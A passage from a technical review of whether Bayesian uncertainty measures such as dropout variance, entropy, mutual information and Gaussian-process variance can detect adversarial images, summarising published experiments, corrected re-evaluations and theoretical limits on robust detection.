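The $\theta_s$ are sampled settings of the weights, five per step here, and both versions subtract the same penalty for moving away from the prior. Suppose two sampled models give the correct label probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The first expression is then $-1.20$, and the second is $\log 0.5 = -0.69$, the same as if both models had given 0.5. Variational inference therefore heavily penalizes a low probability from even one model, while maximum likelihood penalizes it little as long as the average is high. As expected, the networks trained by maximum likelihood had higher predictive variance.

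Däubener and Fischer then attacked the networks with PGD at a strength of 0.25 and measured how well variance and entropy separated attacked images from clean ones. They repeated the test with pictures of letters, which belong to none of the classes, instead of attacked images. The figures are AUROCs averaged over ten training runs.

| Data and training | Variance, attacked | Entropy, attacked | Variance, letters | Entropy, letters |
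|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, maximum likelihood | 0.734 | 0.742 | 0.953 | 0.976 |
| MNIST, variational | 0.624 | 0.697 | 0.955 | 0.932 |
| FashionMNIST, maximum likelihood | 0.509 | 0.537 | 0.873 | 0.814 |
| FashionMNIST, variational | 0.344 | 0.348 | 0.876 | 0.756 |

The AUROC of 0.344 on FashionMNIST means that the sampled models usually agreed more, and so had lower variance, on adversarial images than on clean ones. Rejecting images with low variance instead of high variance would raise the AUROC to 0.656 on FashionMNIST, but the same rule would score 0.376 on MNIST.

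Misclassified clean pictures explain little of the low AUROC. They tend to have high variance, and the FashionMNIST networks got about one in seven clean pictures wrong. But when Däubener and Fischer kept only correctly classified clean pictures and successful attacks, the AUROC rose from 0.344 to just 0.367.

The strength of the attack is a likelier cause. If 0.25 is an $L_\infty$ budget, as is usual for PGD, it is below the standard budget for MNIST but two and a half times the standard for FashionMNIST. The attack may therefore have pushed images deep into the wrong class and lowered their variance, as the long BIM attack did in Feinman and colleagues' tests.

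The network with the worst AUROC on attacked pictures, 0.344, still separated letters from clothing with an AUROC of 0.876. Its variance rose on unfamiliar images but not on attacked ones, which counts against the assumption that adversarial inputs are one more kind of out-of-distribution input.

Entropy did better than variance on attacked pictures in all four rows, but by only 0.004 to 0.073. Variance did better on letters in three of the four. Entropy's large advantage on speech therefore did not carry over to images, where neither score was good enough to use against attacks.

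Even these figures may overstate how well the detectors work. PGD computed each gradient from a single sampled network, and Däubener and Fischer found that attacks using 5 or 100 samples reduced accuracy further, but they reported detection only for the single-sample version. In the speech study, however, averaging the gradient over multiple samples weakened the attack, apparently because the decoder favours outputs that are consistent over time.

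### Testing a batch of inputs instead of one

The tests above are from 2017 to 2020 and mostly use small networks. *USAD*, from June 2026, uses current image classifiers and tests batches of images rather than single ones, checking whether an incoming batch and a reference set of clean images could have come from the same source. It measures variance across inputs within one network, not across plausible models for one input, so good results are no evidence that plausible models disagree on adversarial inputs.

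Both of its statistics use the activations of the classifier's last hidden layer, written $f(x)$ for an image $x$. The first compares how widely the images in each set are scattered. For a set $Z$, the spread is one minus the average similarity between pairs of different images:

$$V(Z) = 1 - \underset{i \neq j}{\mathrm{mean}}\ \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|f(z_i) - f(z_j)\|^2}{b^2}\right).$$

Here $b$ sets how fast similarity falls with distance. The statistic is the squared difference between the spread of the clean set and the spread of the batch. If the average similarity is 0.6 for clean pairs and 0.7 for pairs in the batch, the spreads are 0.4 and 0.3, and the statistic is 0.01. Because the difference is squared, the statistic can detect both attacks that scatter the activations and attacks that bunch them together.

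The second statistic compares how the clean set and the batch react to noise. For each image, the method makes 200 copies with faint random noise (a standard deviation of 1/255), runs them through the network and computes the covariance matrix of their activations. If an image is near a boundary between classes, its activations should move more, or in different directions. The statistic adds the average similarity of the matrices within the clean set to the average similarity within the batch, then subtracts twice the average similarity between the two sets. It is close to zero when the two sets react to noise in similar ways.

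In an artificial two-dimensional problem, each of the two statistics responded to the property it was meant to measure. Widening the batch eightfold raised the first statistic from 0.004 to 0.218 and left the second at zero. Moving the points closer to the boundary, from a distance of 0.5 to 0.02, raised the second from zero to 1.64 and hardly changed the first. The full method combines the two statistics and gives less weight to whatever they have in common on clean data.

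A permutation test sets the cut-off. It pools the clean set and the batch, splits the pool at random into two groups of the original sizes, and recomputes the statistic. It repeats this 100 times and sets the cut-off at the value that 5% of the results exceed. If the batch is clean, the original split is equivalent to another random split, so the test should raise a false alarm at most about 5% of the time.

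As with the conformal cut-off, this holds for any distribution of scores, but only if ordinary traffic resembles the clean set. When the researchers tested batches from CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of unaltered photographs in the same ten classes, the spread statistic flagged 9.75% of them and the noise statistic 7.77%. A defender who has examples from the new source can fix this by resetting the cut-offs. With cut-offs that flagged only 1% of CIFAR-10.1 batches, both statistics still caught over 99% of batches that PGD had altered at a budget of 4/255.

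### Batch size, budget and the share of attacks

The combined test detected fixed attacks very well when every image in the batch was adversarial. On CIFAR-10 with PGD at 4/255, it flagged every batch of ten images, as did the spread statistic alone. The noise statistic flagged 49% of batches of ten and every batch of 50, while the best rival test flagged 75% of batches of ten. The combined test also flagged every batch of 50 when the attacker had built the images against a different network.

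Smaller changes were harder to detect. With batches of 50, the combined test caught 66% of PGD batches at a budget of 1/255, 93% at 2/255 and all of them from 3/255 upwards. Other runs in the same paper, with 100 clean reference images, gave about 80% and 78% for the two smallest budgets, so the exact figures for weak attacks are uncertain. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the detection rate with a ResNet-50 classifier was 22% at 1/255 and 81% at 2/255. With a vision transformer it was 100% at every budget, although the spread statistic alone caught only 64% of FGSM batches even at 8/255.

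Most traffic is clean, so in practice the share of adversarial images matters more than either of these. The next table gives the combined test's detection rate for PGD at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, with 100 clean reference images.

| Adversarial share | Batch of 50 | Batch of 200 | Batch of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 89% | 96% |
| 5% | 15% | 32% | 40% |
| 2% | 5% | 9% | 11% |
| 1% | none in batch | 6% | 7% |

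A clean batch triggers the alarm about 5% of the time, so the test is close to useless when only 1% or 2% of a batch is adversarial. According to an approximate analysis in *USAD*, detecting an adversarial share half as large requires about four times the effective sample size, which is $nm/(n+m)$ for $n$ clean reference images and a batch of $m$. With 100 reference images, raising the batch from 50 to 1,000 increases the effective size only from 33 to 91, and it stays below 100 however large the batch is, so a defender would have to enlarge the reference set as well.

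The combined test can also flag fewer attacked batches than the spread statistic alone. At 4/255, with ten adversarial images in a batch of 50, it flagged only 35% of batches, while the spread statistic flagged 78%. An alarm also does not identify which images were altered. The method can rank the images in a batch by how much each contributed to the result, but its false-alarm guarantee covers only the batch as a whole.

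### From a detectable signal to a secure detector

A fixed attack changes an image in the direction that most rapidly increases the classifier's loss. A high detection rate shows that the resulting images carry a signal the detector can pick up. But security requires that no image within the perturbation budget both fools the classifier and scores below the detector's cut-off. A fixed attack doesn't search for such an image, so its failure to find one is weak evidence that none exists.

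*USAD* shows how much detection rates can differ between fixed and adaptive attacks. Its adaptive attacker uses PGD to maximize the classifier's loss minus the detection statistic, searching for misclassified inputs with a low statistic. The table gives detection rates on CIFAR-10 for perturbations of up to 4/255, first under the fixed attack and then under the adaptive one.

| Batch size | Spread alone | Noise covariance alone | Combined |
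|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% / 19% | 49% / 39% | 100% / 82% |
| 30 | 100% / 42% | 96% / 77% | 100% / 100% |
| 50 | 100% / 61% | 100% / 91% | 100% / 100% |

The spread statistic was perfect against the fixed attack, but its performance fell the most under the adaptive one, so the ranking under fixed attacks predicted robustness poorly. The combined test still performed well, but the paper's PGD attacks used only five steps, compared with 40 in Wan and Yang's tests.

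A stronger adaptive attack, a version of Carlini–Wagner with 200 steps per image, reduced the combined test's detection rate to 44.8% with batches of 50. PFD, a 2025 detector that judges images one at a time, caught none of the images that the same method produced against it. Part of the drop in the combined test's detection rate may come from the size of the changes, because the test is weaker against small ones. Their average Euclidean length was 0.072, about a twelfth of the maximum for PGD at 4/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. The paper gives no result for a fixed Carlini–Wagner attack with changes this small, so its results don't separate the effect of evading the detector from the effect of changing the image less.

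## Tests against informed attackers, and corrected re-evaluations

A security claim covers every image an attacker could submit within the budget. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) defines a detector as robust on a clean image at budget $\varepsilon$ if it accepts and correctly labels that image, and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within distance $\varepsilon$. The results in *USAD* showed that success against fixed attacks does not establish this. Testing a security claim requires an adaptive attack, and a detector that withstands one adaptive attack may still fail against a better one.

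In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner tested ten detectors against informed attackers, and the detectors generally failed. Smith and Gal describe Feinman and colleagues' dropout detector as a partial exception, but Feng and colleagues count it as broken too.

### Why Smith and Gal preferred mutual information

A year later, Smith and Gal argued that earlier work had paid too little attention to the choice of score. A detector that uses predictive entropy will reject clean but ambiguous digits, while mutual information should stay low on them.

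They checked this by blending pairs of MNIST digits in two ways. The first averages the pixels, producing an image of two overlaid digits that resembles nothing in the training data. The second uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to a short code and rebuilds it. Averaging two codes and rebuilding the image gives something more like a digit a person might have written. Entropy was high for both kinds of blend wherever the class was unclear. Mutual information peaked for the pixel blends but stayed roughly constant for the autoencoder blends. Across 3,000 random pairs, mutual information was the only one of the two measures that separated the two kinds of blend.

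Smith and Gal also mapped where dropout's uncertainty fails. They trained an autoencoder with a two-dimensional code, decoded an image at each point in that plane, and measured the dropout network's uncertainty about it. The uncertainty looked sensible near the training data. Further out, the map had holes like those Gal and Smith found, where the decoded image was nonsense but the network's prediction was still confident. The network classified one such image, which looked like no digit, as a 2 with high confidence. In other large regions far from the data, entropy was high but mutual information was low, meaning that the sampled networks gave similarly uncertain predictions.

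Smith and Gal's explanation for the holes is that dropout describes the posterior only near one solution and misses the others. Here too, an ensemble of dropout networks filled only some of the holes. Smith and Gal judged this by eye from the maps and did not test whether the ensemble detects attacks better.

### The cats-and-dogs test

Because many defences had worked only on MNIST, Smith and Gal also ran a test on photographs of cats and dogs. They took a ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier already trained on ImageNet, and replaced its final layer with a dropout layer and a new output layer. They ran each photograph through the network 20 times. Dropout acted only on the new part, so all 20 sampled models shared the same convolutional layers and could differ only in how they weighted the same features.

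The detector had to separate adversarial photographs from a mix of clean photographs and ones with random noise. The attacks were FGSM, BIM and the momentum iterative method (MIM), a variant of BIM that had won a recent competition. The table gives AUROCs, except in the last column, which gives the share of photographs on which the attack changed the dropout network's predicted label.

| Attack and budget | Entropy, no dropout | Entropy, dropout | Mutual information | Mutual information, successful attacks only | Label changed |
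|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, 5/255 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 56% |
| BIM, 5/255 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 90% |
| MIM, 5/255 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 92% |
| FGSM, 10/255 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 55% |
| BIM, 10/255 | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 92% |
| MIM, 10/255 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 91% |

Smith and Gal concluded that only mutual information was useful. Even at face value, their results give this modest support, since an AUROC of 0.73 is well short of what a working detector needs and mutual information was no better than chance on successful FGSM attacks. Entropy scored far below chance against BIM and MIM because the dropout network was much more confident about photographs altered by those attacks than about clean and noisy ones. A rule that rejected low-entropy inputs would have scored 0.93 or more against both attacks.

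They also wrote that dropout networks are harder to attack than ordinary ones, but in their table all six attacks changed the label more often with dropout switched on (for example, 90% against 76% for BIM at the smaller budget). The dropout version was less accurate to begin with, which may account for some of the difference.

### The errors in the code

Feng and colleagues examined the published code for the cats-and-dogs test and found three errors.

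The network's batch-normalisation layers were in training mode, so they rescaled activations using the statistics of the whole batch. The code ran clean, noisy and adversarial photographs in separate batches, so a photograph's score could reflect which group it came from.

The code also clipped the noisy photographs' pixel values to between 0 and 1, although they ranged from 0 to 255. This destroyed most of the content and made the photographs nearly identical, with very low mutual information. Low scores on non-adversarial images raise the AUROC, so the mistake increased it without making attacks easier to detect.

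The third error weakened the attack. The network already output probabilities, but the attack software applied softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities, a second time. This pulls the probabilities towards an even split. In a two-class problem, 0.99 becomes 0.73. As a result, the attack followed the gradient of the wrong loss.

With the errors corrected, Feng and colleagues repeated the test at a budget of 10/255 and plotted selective accuracy, the accuracy on the images left after rejecting a given share, most uncertain first. If a detector works, accuracy rises as it rejects more images. The corrected curves were flat or falling, so rejecting uncertain images removed at least as many clean ones as adversarial ones. Mutual information had no advantage over entropy. These results held even for ten-step PGD aimed only at the classifier. A stronger attack that also took the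 uncertainty into account cut the network's accuracy to 2% and got past the detector.

Feng and colleagues did not recompute the AUROCs, so there is no corrected figure to compare with 0.73, and nobody has worked out how much each error contributed. The corrections do not affect the blending experiment, which used no attacks. Mutual information may well respond to images unlike the training data, but the corrected test is evidence that it does not respond this way to attacked photographs, at least when dropout acts on a single layer.

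The double softmax appeared in all four papers whose code Feng and colleagues checked. The other three were about the accuracy of Bayesian networks under attack. In one of them, Carbone, Bortolussi and others had reported that an HMC network kept 97% accuracy on MNIST under PGD, but its accuracy was 2.2% in the re-evaluation. Very large scores had also caused numerical overflow, which made many gradients exactly zero. A gradient attack cannot change an image when the gradient is zero, so the network looked robust. Feng and colleagues recommend monitoring the gradients during a test and raising the attack budget until the model breaks, because if it never breaks, the attack is probably faulty.

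### Average selective accuracy

For their own tests, Feng and colleagues trained networks with HMC, dropout and two kinds of variational inference. One approximates the posterior over weights, and the other, which they regard as the state of the art, works with the functions the weights produce. They used predictive entropy as the detector's score because they had seen no benefit from using the epistemic part alone. Their results are therefore indirect evidence about predictive variance.

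Each test set was half clean and half adversarial. They rejected the most uncertain images, from 0% to 99% of the set in steps of 1%, and computed the accuracy on the rest each time. Average selective accuracy is the mean of these hundred results. If the network gets every clean image right and every adversarial image wrong, a perfect detector starts at 50% accuracy and reaches 100% once it has rejected half of the images. The worst detector rejects all the clean images first and reaches 0% at the same point, while a random one stays at 50%.

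Feng and colleagues give 87.5% as the maximum and 12.5% as the minimum, which assumes that accuracy changes in a straight line. It actually follows a curve. After rejecting a share $r$ of the images, up to one half, a perfect detector has an accuracy of

$$A(r) = \frac{0.5}{1-r},$$

so rejecting a quarter of the images gives 67%, where the straight line would give 75%. The true limits are close to 84.5% and 15.5%. This matters for reading the lowest scores, which are nearer to the worst possible result than they seem.

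The table gives the results in percent. The last column is for an adaptive attack, which targets the uncertainty as well as the label. The CIFAR-10 network was a ResNet-18, and the others were four-layer convolutional networks.

| Data | Method | FGSM | PGD | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | HMC | 87 | 63 | 60 |
| MNIST | Dropout | 83 | 25 | 27 |
| MNIST | Variational, weights | 75 | 35 | 20 |
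| MNIST | Variational, functions | 89 | 39 | 18 |
| FashionMNIST | HMC | 76 | 48 | 41 |
| FashionMNIST | Dropout | 75 | 32 | 29 |
| FashionMNIST | Variational, weights | 62 | 31 | 25 |
| FashionMNIST | Variational, functions | 70 | 31 | 24 |
| CIFAR-10 | Dropout | 77 | 23 | 20 |
| CIFAR-10 | Variational, weights | 82 | 20 | 20 |
| CIFAR-10 | Variational, functions | 85 | 21 | 20 |

With dropout on MNIST, the score was 83% under FGSM and 25% under PGD. On CIFAR-10 it was 23% under PGD. This PGD attack was fixed and aimed only at accuracy, so the detector failed even against an attacker who wasn't trying to avoid it. PGD images had lower entropy than clean images, but FGSM images did not. Feinman and colleagues had seen the same pattern in dropout variance when BIM ran for a fixed number of steps.

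The FGSM column slightly overstates the detectors' performance. FGSM left some images correctly classified (42% for the function-based network on MNIST), and these raise the score regardless of how the detector ranks them, which is why three of the scores exceed 84.5%. PGD left almost no images correctly classified on MNIST, so the scale applies there nearly as described.

HMC did much better than the other methods under PGD. On MNIST it scored 63%, clearly above chance, and it still scored 60% against the adaptive attack. Feng and colleagues omit this from their summary, where they describe every method as failing and coming close to the minimum. The result gives some support to Smith and Gal's view that dropout fails because it approximates the posterior poorly, and that a better approximation would keep more of the signal. The support is limited because HMC fell below chance on FashionMNIST,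 the network had only about 100,000 parameters, and a stronger attack might do better. HMC also did not protect the classifier itself, whose accuracy on MNIST under PGD was 0.6%.

### A four-layer network and a ResNet-18 on the same data

Feng and colleagues' appendix allows a rough comparison by depth, because they trained both a four-layer network and an 18-layer ResNet-18 on MNIST and FashionMNIST. For these two networks, they report only the average negative log-likelihood of the accepted images. This is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct class, so lower is better and a confident mistake raises it sharply. Each cell gives the four-layer network first and the ResNet-18 second.

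| Data | Method | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Dropout | 1.70 / 1.60 | 10.42 / 10.60 |
| MNIST | Variational, weights | 2.48 / 1.53 | 8.75 / 11.11 |
| MNIST | Variational, functions | 0.42 / 0.84 | 7.48 / 9.12 |
| FashionMNIST | Dropout | 2.77 / 3.58 | 9.34 / 11.01 |
| FashionMNIST | Variational, weights | 4.15 / 1.63 | 9.23 / 9.84 |
| FashionMNIST | Variational, functions | 1.83 / 1.69 | 8.75 / 10.65 |

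The deeper network did worse under PGD in all six comparisons, and better under FGSM in four of the six. These results are compatible with depth weakening the signal, but they are weak evidence for it, because the ResNet-18 also has a different design and far more parameters. On MNIST it trained for 10 passes through the data, against 200 for the small network, and it did worse on randomly noisy digits too. A network that is more confident in its mistakes also scores worse on this measure, even if the detector ranks the images equally well. Feng and colleagues draw no conclusion about depth.

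### What a robust detector would imply

Tramèr proved that, at least with unlimited computing time, robust detection is only slightly easier than robust classification, even though a detector may refuse to answer. One can turn any detector that is robust at budget $\varepsilon$ into a classifier that is robust at $\varepsilon/2$.

The classifier takes an image $\hat{x}$ that someone may have altered by up to $\varepsilon/2$, and runs the detector on it. If the detector accepts $\hat{x}$, the classifier gives the detector's label. Otherwise it searches all images within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for one that the detector accepts, and gives that image's label. The search must succeed, because the original clean image $x$ is within reach and the detector accepts it. Whatever image $x'$ the search finds, the triangle inequality gives

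$$d(x, x') \le d(x, \hat{x}) + d(\hat{x}, x') \le \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2} + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2} = \varepsilon ,$$

so $x'$ is within the detector's budget, and a robust detector that accepts it must label it correctly. Error-correcting codes work the same way, in that a code able to detect a given number of errors can correct half as many. Tramèr also proved the converse. A classifier robust at $\varepsilon/2$ becomes a detector robust at $\varepsilon$ if it rejects every image that has a differently labelled image within $\varepsilon/2$.

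The construction has to search all the images within the budget for one that a deep network accepts, and no known method can do this reliably for images with thousands of pixels. The theorem therefore does not provide a usable classifier or rule out a good detector. Tramèr argues that it is still informative, because the construction needs no extra training data, and a lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computation does. If so, a claim of robust detection at 8/255 deserves as much doubt as a claim of equally robust classification at 4/255.

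Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors, estimating each one's robust accuracy as at least one minus the sum of its false positive rate, its miss rate and the classifier's ordinary error rate. Twelve of them implied classifiers far better than any that existed in 2021. Lee and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 implied 81% accuracy for perturbations of 10/255, where the best classifier reached 59%. Feinman and colleagues' results implied 43% at a Euclidean distance of 1.35, where the best classifier reached 36%. According to Tramèr, the main cause was that most of the papers tested only fixed attacks but treated the results as if they held for all attacks. The check cannot refute a paper that claims only to detect the attacks it tested.

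Weak attacks cannot inflate mathematically guaranteed accuracy, which makes it useful for comparing detectors with classifiers. One detector had a guaranteed accuracy of 37% at a perturbation budget of 8/255, while a classifier had 39% at 4/255. When both budgets were doubled, the detector had 32% and the classifier 33%. These results are close to what the theorem predicts.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

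More recent tests mostly support Feng and colleagues' findings on undefended Bayesian networks. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, trained a very small Bayesian network, with two hidden layers of ten units, to recognise MNIST digits, and used predictive entropy to tell digits from letters. Changes with a Euclidean length of at most 0.5 nearly removed the difference in entropy between digits and letters. Accuracy on the images the filter kept, those with the lowest entropy, then fell sharply, whatever share it kept. Raising a digit's entropy was easier than lowering a letter's. A digit with raised entropy may still be classified correctly, so it need not be an adversarial example, but it causes a false alarm. An attacker could use such inputs to make a detector reject legitimate traffic.

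*Attribution Graphs and Causal Probing for Mechanistic Discovery and Bias Repair* (2025) reports the opposite for a classifier of face photographs. Dropout uncertainty rose sharply under FGSM, BIM and PGD, and the paper recommends it as a warning signal in deployed systems. But these attacks target only the classifier, so the result is weak evidence that the signal would work against an attacker who knows the uncertainty is being monitored.

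Training a network on attacks may help more than using a better uncertainty score. In a follow-up, *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025) found that an undefended Bayesian network correctly classified 96% of clean MNIST digits and 6% of digits altered by PGD at a Euclidean budget of 2. A network trained on a random mixture of attacks reached 97% and 70%. It was also among the best when they mixed digits with clothing pictures, attacked both, and discarded the more uncertain half. The attack on the digits in that test was mild, however, since even the undefended network correctly classified 53% of the altered digits at the same budget of 2.

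The standard defence for ordinary networks is adversarial training, in which the network learns from adversarial examples made during training. Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* that this training also narrows the range of uncertainty an attacker can reach from a given image, and support this with tests on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. However, a detector needs wrong answers to have higher uncertainty than right ones, and a narrow range does not guarantee this.

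Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026), in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, tested how well entropy ranks images for rejection under six existing kinds of adversarial training. They used AutoAttack, a standard suite of strong attacks on the classifier, at 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Networks that were more accurate under attack did not reliably rank images better. For three strong methods, keeping errors to 5% of the accepted images meant accepting only 18% to 26% of the attacked images, although the networks classified about half of all attacked images correctly. The paper's own method trains the network to keep its uncertainty stable under attack. It reduced the share of inputs that were accepted but misclassified from 7.7%, for the best existing method, to 6.5%, averaged over all cut-offs and over clean and attacked images.

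Both of these studies of adversarial training measured the entropy of a single network's prediction. Ledda and colleagues know of only one earlier study, their own, that attacked epistemic uncertainty in this setting. They attribute this to a shortage of adversarially trained Bayesian networks, which are needed to test the variance between plausible models.

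## The Gaussian process experiment that varied the number of layers

Feng and colleagues' two networks differed in more than depth. Cardelli and colleagues could vary the number of layers alone because they used Gaussian processes, where depth is a setting in the kernel and a formula gives the predictive variance. Their 2018 paper is mainly about guarantees against small changes to an input. The claim that variance thresholding works less well in deeper models comes from an analysis of less than a page near the end.

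### How a very wide network becomes a Gaussian process

Under a typical Bayesian prior, a network's weights are random and independent. Each output is the sum of a bias and contributions from all $N$ units of the last hidden layer. If the variance of the weights shrinks in proportion to $1/N$, the sum keeps a stable size as $N$ grows, and its distribution approaches a Gaussian by the central limit theorem. In the limit, the outputs at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian, which is the definition of a Gaussian process.

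*Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* (Lee, Bahri and colleagues, 2017) extended this argument to deep networks one layer at a time. Once a layer is infinitely wide, its units behave as independent Gaussian processes, so the next layer again adds up independent terms. Applying a formula once per layer gives the kernel of the whole network. *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks* (Matthews, Rowland and colleagues, 2018) proved under broad conditions that the result also holds when all the layers widen together.

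Conditioning this Gaussian process on training data gives the same predictions as exact Bayesian training of the infinitely wide network. Most networks learn by gradient descent instead, and Lee, Bahri and colleagues left open whether that approximates Bayesian inference. They found that ordinary networks became more accurate as they got wider, approaching the accuracy of the Gaussian process. With 50,000 MNIST training images and ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, the best Gaussian process reached 98.75% accuracy and the best trained network 98.64%. Similar accuracy doesn't imply similar variance. Matthews and colleagues compared the predictions of finite Bayesian networks with those of Gaussian processes more directly, and found very close agreement in some cases.

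### The posterior variance

Let $K(x,x')$ be the kernel, $k(x)$ the list of covariances between the output at $x$ and the outputs at the $N$ training inputs, and $K_D$ the table of covariances among the training inputs themselves. The variance at $x$ after training is

$$v(x) = K(x,x) - k(x)^\top K_D^{-1}\, k(x).$$

The first term is the variance before training, and the second is the reduction due to the data. With one training image and a starting variance of 1, the formula becomes $1-\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the outputs at the two images. A correlation of 0.95 leaves a variance of 0.0975, and a correlation of 0.90 leaves 0.19. (Lee, Bahri and colleagues also add a noise term to $K_D$, which Cardelli and colleagues leave out.)

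The formula for the predictive variance does not include the training labels. Once the kernel is fixed, the variance depends only on where an input lies relative to the training inputs, not on which class the model predicts. It can still be a useful warning of error. Lee, Bahri and colleagues found that predicted variance closely tracked the actual squared error, although each point in their comparison was an average over 100 test images, so the result is weaker evidence about any single image.

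Both papers treat classification as regression. Lee, Bahri and colleagues used a target of 0.9 for the correct digit and −0.1 for the other nine. All ten outputs share one kernel, so they share one variance. It is the variance of a score, not a probability, so the limit of $\bar p(1-\bar p)$ does not apply, and a confident mistake does not by itself reduce it. Feinman and colleagues found low variance after long BIM attacks pushed images deep into the wrong class, but any loss of signal in this model must have a different cause.

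### Normalised variance

For a clean image $x^*$ and a set $T$ of permitted alterations, Cardelli and colleagues compute

$$R(x^*) = \frac{\max_{x \in T} v(x)}{v(x^*)} ,$$

the highest variance that any altered copy can have, divided by the variance of the clean image. The set includes the clean image itself, so the ratio is never below 1. In the example with one training image, an alteration that lowers the correlation from 0.95 to 0.90 nearly doubles the variance, for a ratio of 1.95.

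Each extra layer multiplies the variance before training by about 1.6 at the weight variance Cardelli and colleagues used for their main model (3.19, with no bias). Raw variances would therefore grow with depth even if altered images stood out no more than they did with fewer layers. Dividing by the clean variance removes this common factor, so different depths can be compared.

### Bounding the maximum instead of sampling it

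The set $T$ contains infinitely many images, and checking a sample of them could miss the highest variance. For a problem with two inputs, Cardelli and colleagues could use a grid with 45 values per input, or 2,025 points. For a patch of 25 pixels, a grid this fine would have $45^{25}$ points, about $2 \times 10^{41}$, so they instead compute a value that the variance provably cannot exceed anywhere in $T$.

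The method first encloses the kernel between straight lines. Most common kernels compute a simple function of the two images, such as their squared distance or dot product, and then apply a curve that converts the result into a covariance. For a given training image, the simple function stays within some interval as the altered image varies over $T$. Where the curve bends upwards on that interval, a tangent lies below it and the chord joining its ends lies above it; where it bends downwards, the tangent lies above and the chord below. For the curve $e^{-u}$ with $u$ between 0.5 and 1, the midpoint tangent and the chord are at most 0.016 apart, and halving the interval reduces the gap to about 0.004.

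The next step uses these lines to bound the variance. Cardelli and colleagues rescale every image to the same length, which makes $K(x,x)$ constant, so the variance is highest where the subtracted term $k^\top K_D^{-1} k$ is lowest. As a function of the pixels, that term can have many separate low points, and a search could stop at the wrong one. As a function of the covariances, it is bowl-shaped with a single lowest value, so the method treats the covariances as free variables and requires only that each lies between its two lines.

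This is a convex quadratic program, which standard software can solve for the overall minimum. *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Gaussian Processes* (Patanè, Blaas and colleagues, 2021) describes it in full. The free variables can take combinations of values that no real image would produce, so the bound on the variance may be too high, but it cannot be too low. Computing $v$ at any image in $T$ gives a lower bound on the maximum.

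Branch and bound then narrows the gap. Suppose the first calculation places the ratio between 1.8 and 2.4. The algorithm splits $T$ into two smaller boxes and bounds each again, and the lines now fit more closely because the intervals are shorter. If the ratio cannot exceed 1.7 in one box, the algorithm can discard it and split the other. Blaas, Cardelli and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Classification with Gaussian Processes*, proved that a scheme of this kind finds the extremes of the class probabilities to within any chosen error in finitely many steps. The number of steps can grow exponentially with the number of pixels that may change, so Cardelli and colleagues altered small patches rather than whole images.

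### Three digits, one patch each

Cardelli and colleagues chose three random images from the MNIST test set. They used SIFT, a standard method for finding distinctive points in a picture, to select patches, and ranked the patches by the strength SIFT assigned them. For the variance analysis they altered only the top-ranked patch of each image, changing each of its pixels by up to 0.15. They varied the number of layers from 1 to 10 and the number of training images from 100 to 2,000. Accuracy on the full test set ranged from 77% with 100 training images to 95% with 2,000.

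Before the variance analysis, they had measured how robust each patch was. Their measure is the probability that a function drawn from the trained Gaussian process falls, somewhere in $T$, more than $\delta$ below its score for the correct digit on the clean image. Checking one altered image at a time would not answer this. If ten altered images were each safe with probability 0.85, independently of one another, the chance that all ten were safe would be only 0.197. For a whole neighbourhood, Cardelli and colleagues prove that the probability of such a fall is at most

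$$e^{-\eta^2/(2\xi)} .$$

Here $\xi$ is the highest variance, over $T$, of the difference between the clean and altered scores. The number $\eta$, which must be positive, is $\delta$ minus both the largest fall in the mean prediction and an allowance for the size of $T$. With $\eta = 0.1$, doubling $\xi$ from 0.002 to 0.004 raises the bound from 8% to 29%.

They computed this bound for 14 patches. Raising the permitted pixel change from 0.05 to 0.15 almost doubled the bound for some patches and hardly affected it for others. SIFT's ranking of the patches had no clear relation to robustness. The variance analysis used only the top-ranked patch, which therefore may not be the best place to attack.

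### More data raised the ratio, and more layers lowered it

The ratio rose steadily with the number of training images for all three digits. Extra data can only lower the variance of a Gaussian process with a fixed kernel, so the ratio rises when the variance falls by a larger proportion at the clean image than at the altered one. For example, if the clean variance fell from 0.04 to 0.01 and the altered variance from 0.05 to 0.02, the ratio would rise from 1.25 to 2 while the difference stayed at 0.01. Cardelli and colleagues interpret the trend as the model growing more confident about natural images than about artificial ones.

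Adding layers had the opposite effect. The ratio fell quickly and then levelled off at a plateau.

In slides about the work, Cardelli and colleagues show the three plots with their scales, which run from roughly 1.2 to 2.2 for one digit, 1.02 to 1.16 for another and 1.1 to 1.5 for the third. The signal was weak for the digit with the lowest ratios, because no permitted change to the patch raised the variance by much more than 16% at any depth or training-set size.

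The digits with less robust patches had higher ratios, and Cardelli and colleagues take this as a sign that model uncertainty is related to the existence of nearby adversarial examples. The evidence is thin because two rankings of three items agree by chance one time in six, and the two measures are not independent, since the robustness bound increases with the variance around the image.

Cardelli and colleagues write that the effect of depth "seems to point to" variance thresholding being less effective with more complex architectures, and that this could explain the mixed results of such defences. "More complex" can only mean deeper here, because every layer in the model is infinitely wide.

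### What the ratio means for a fixed cut-off

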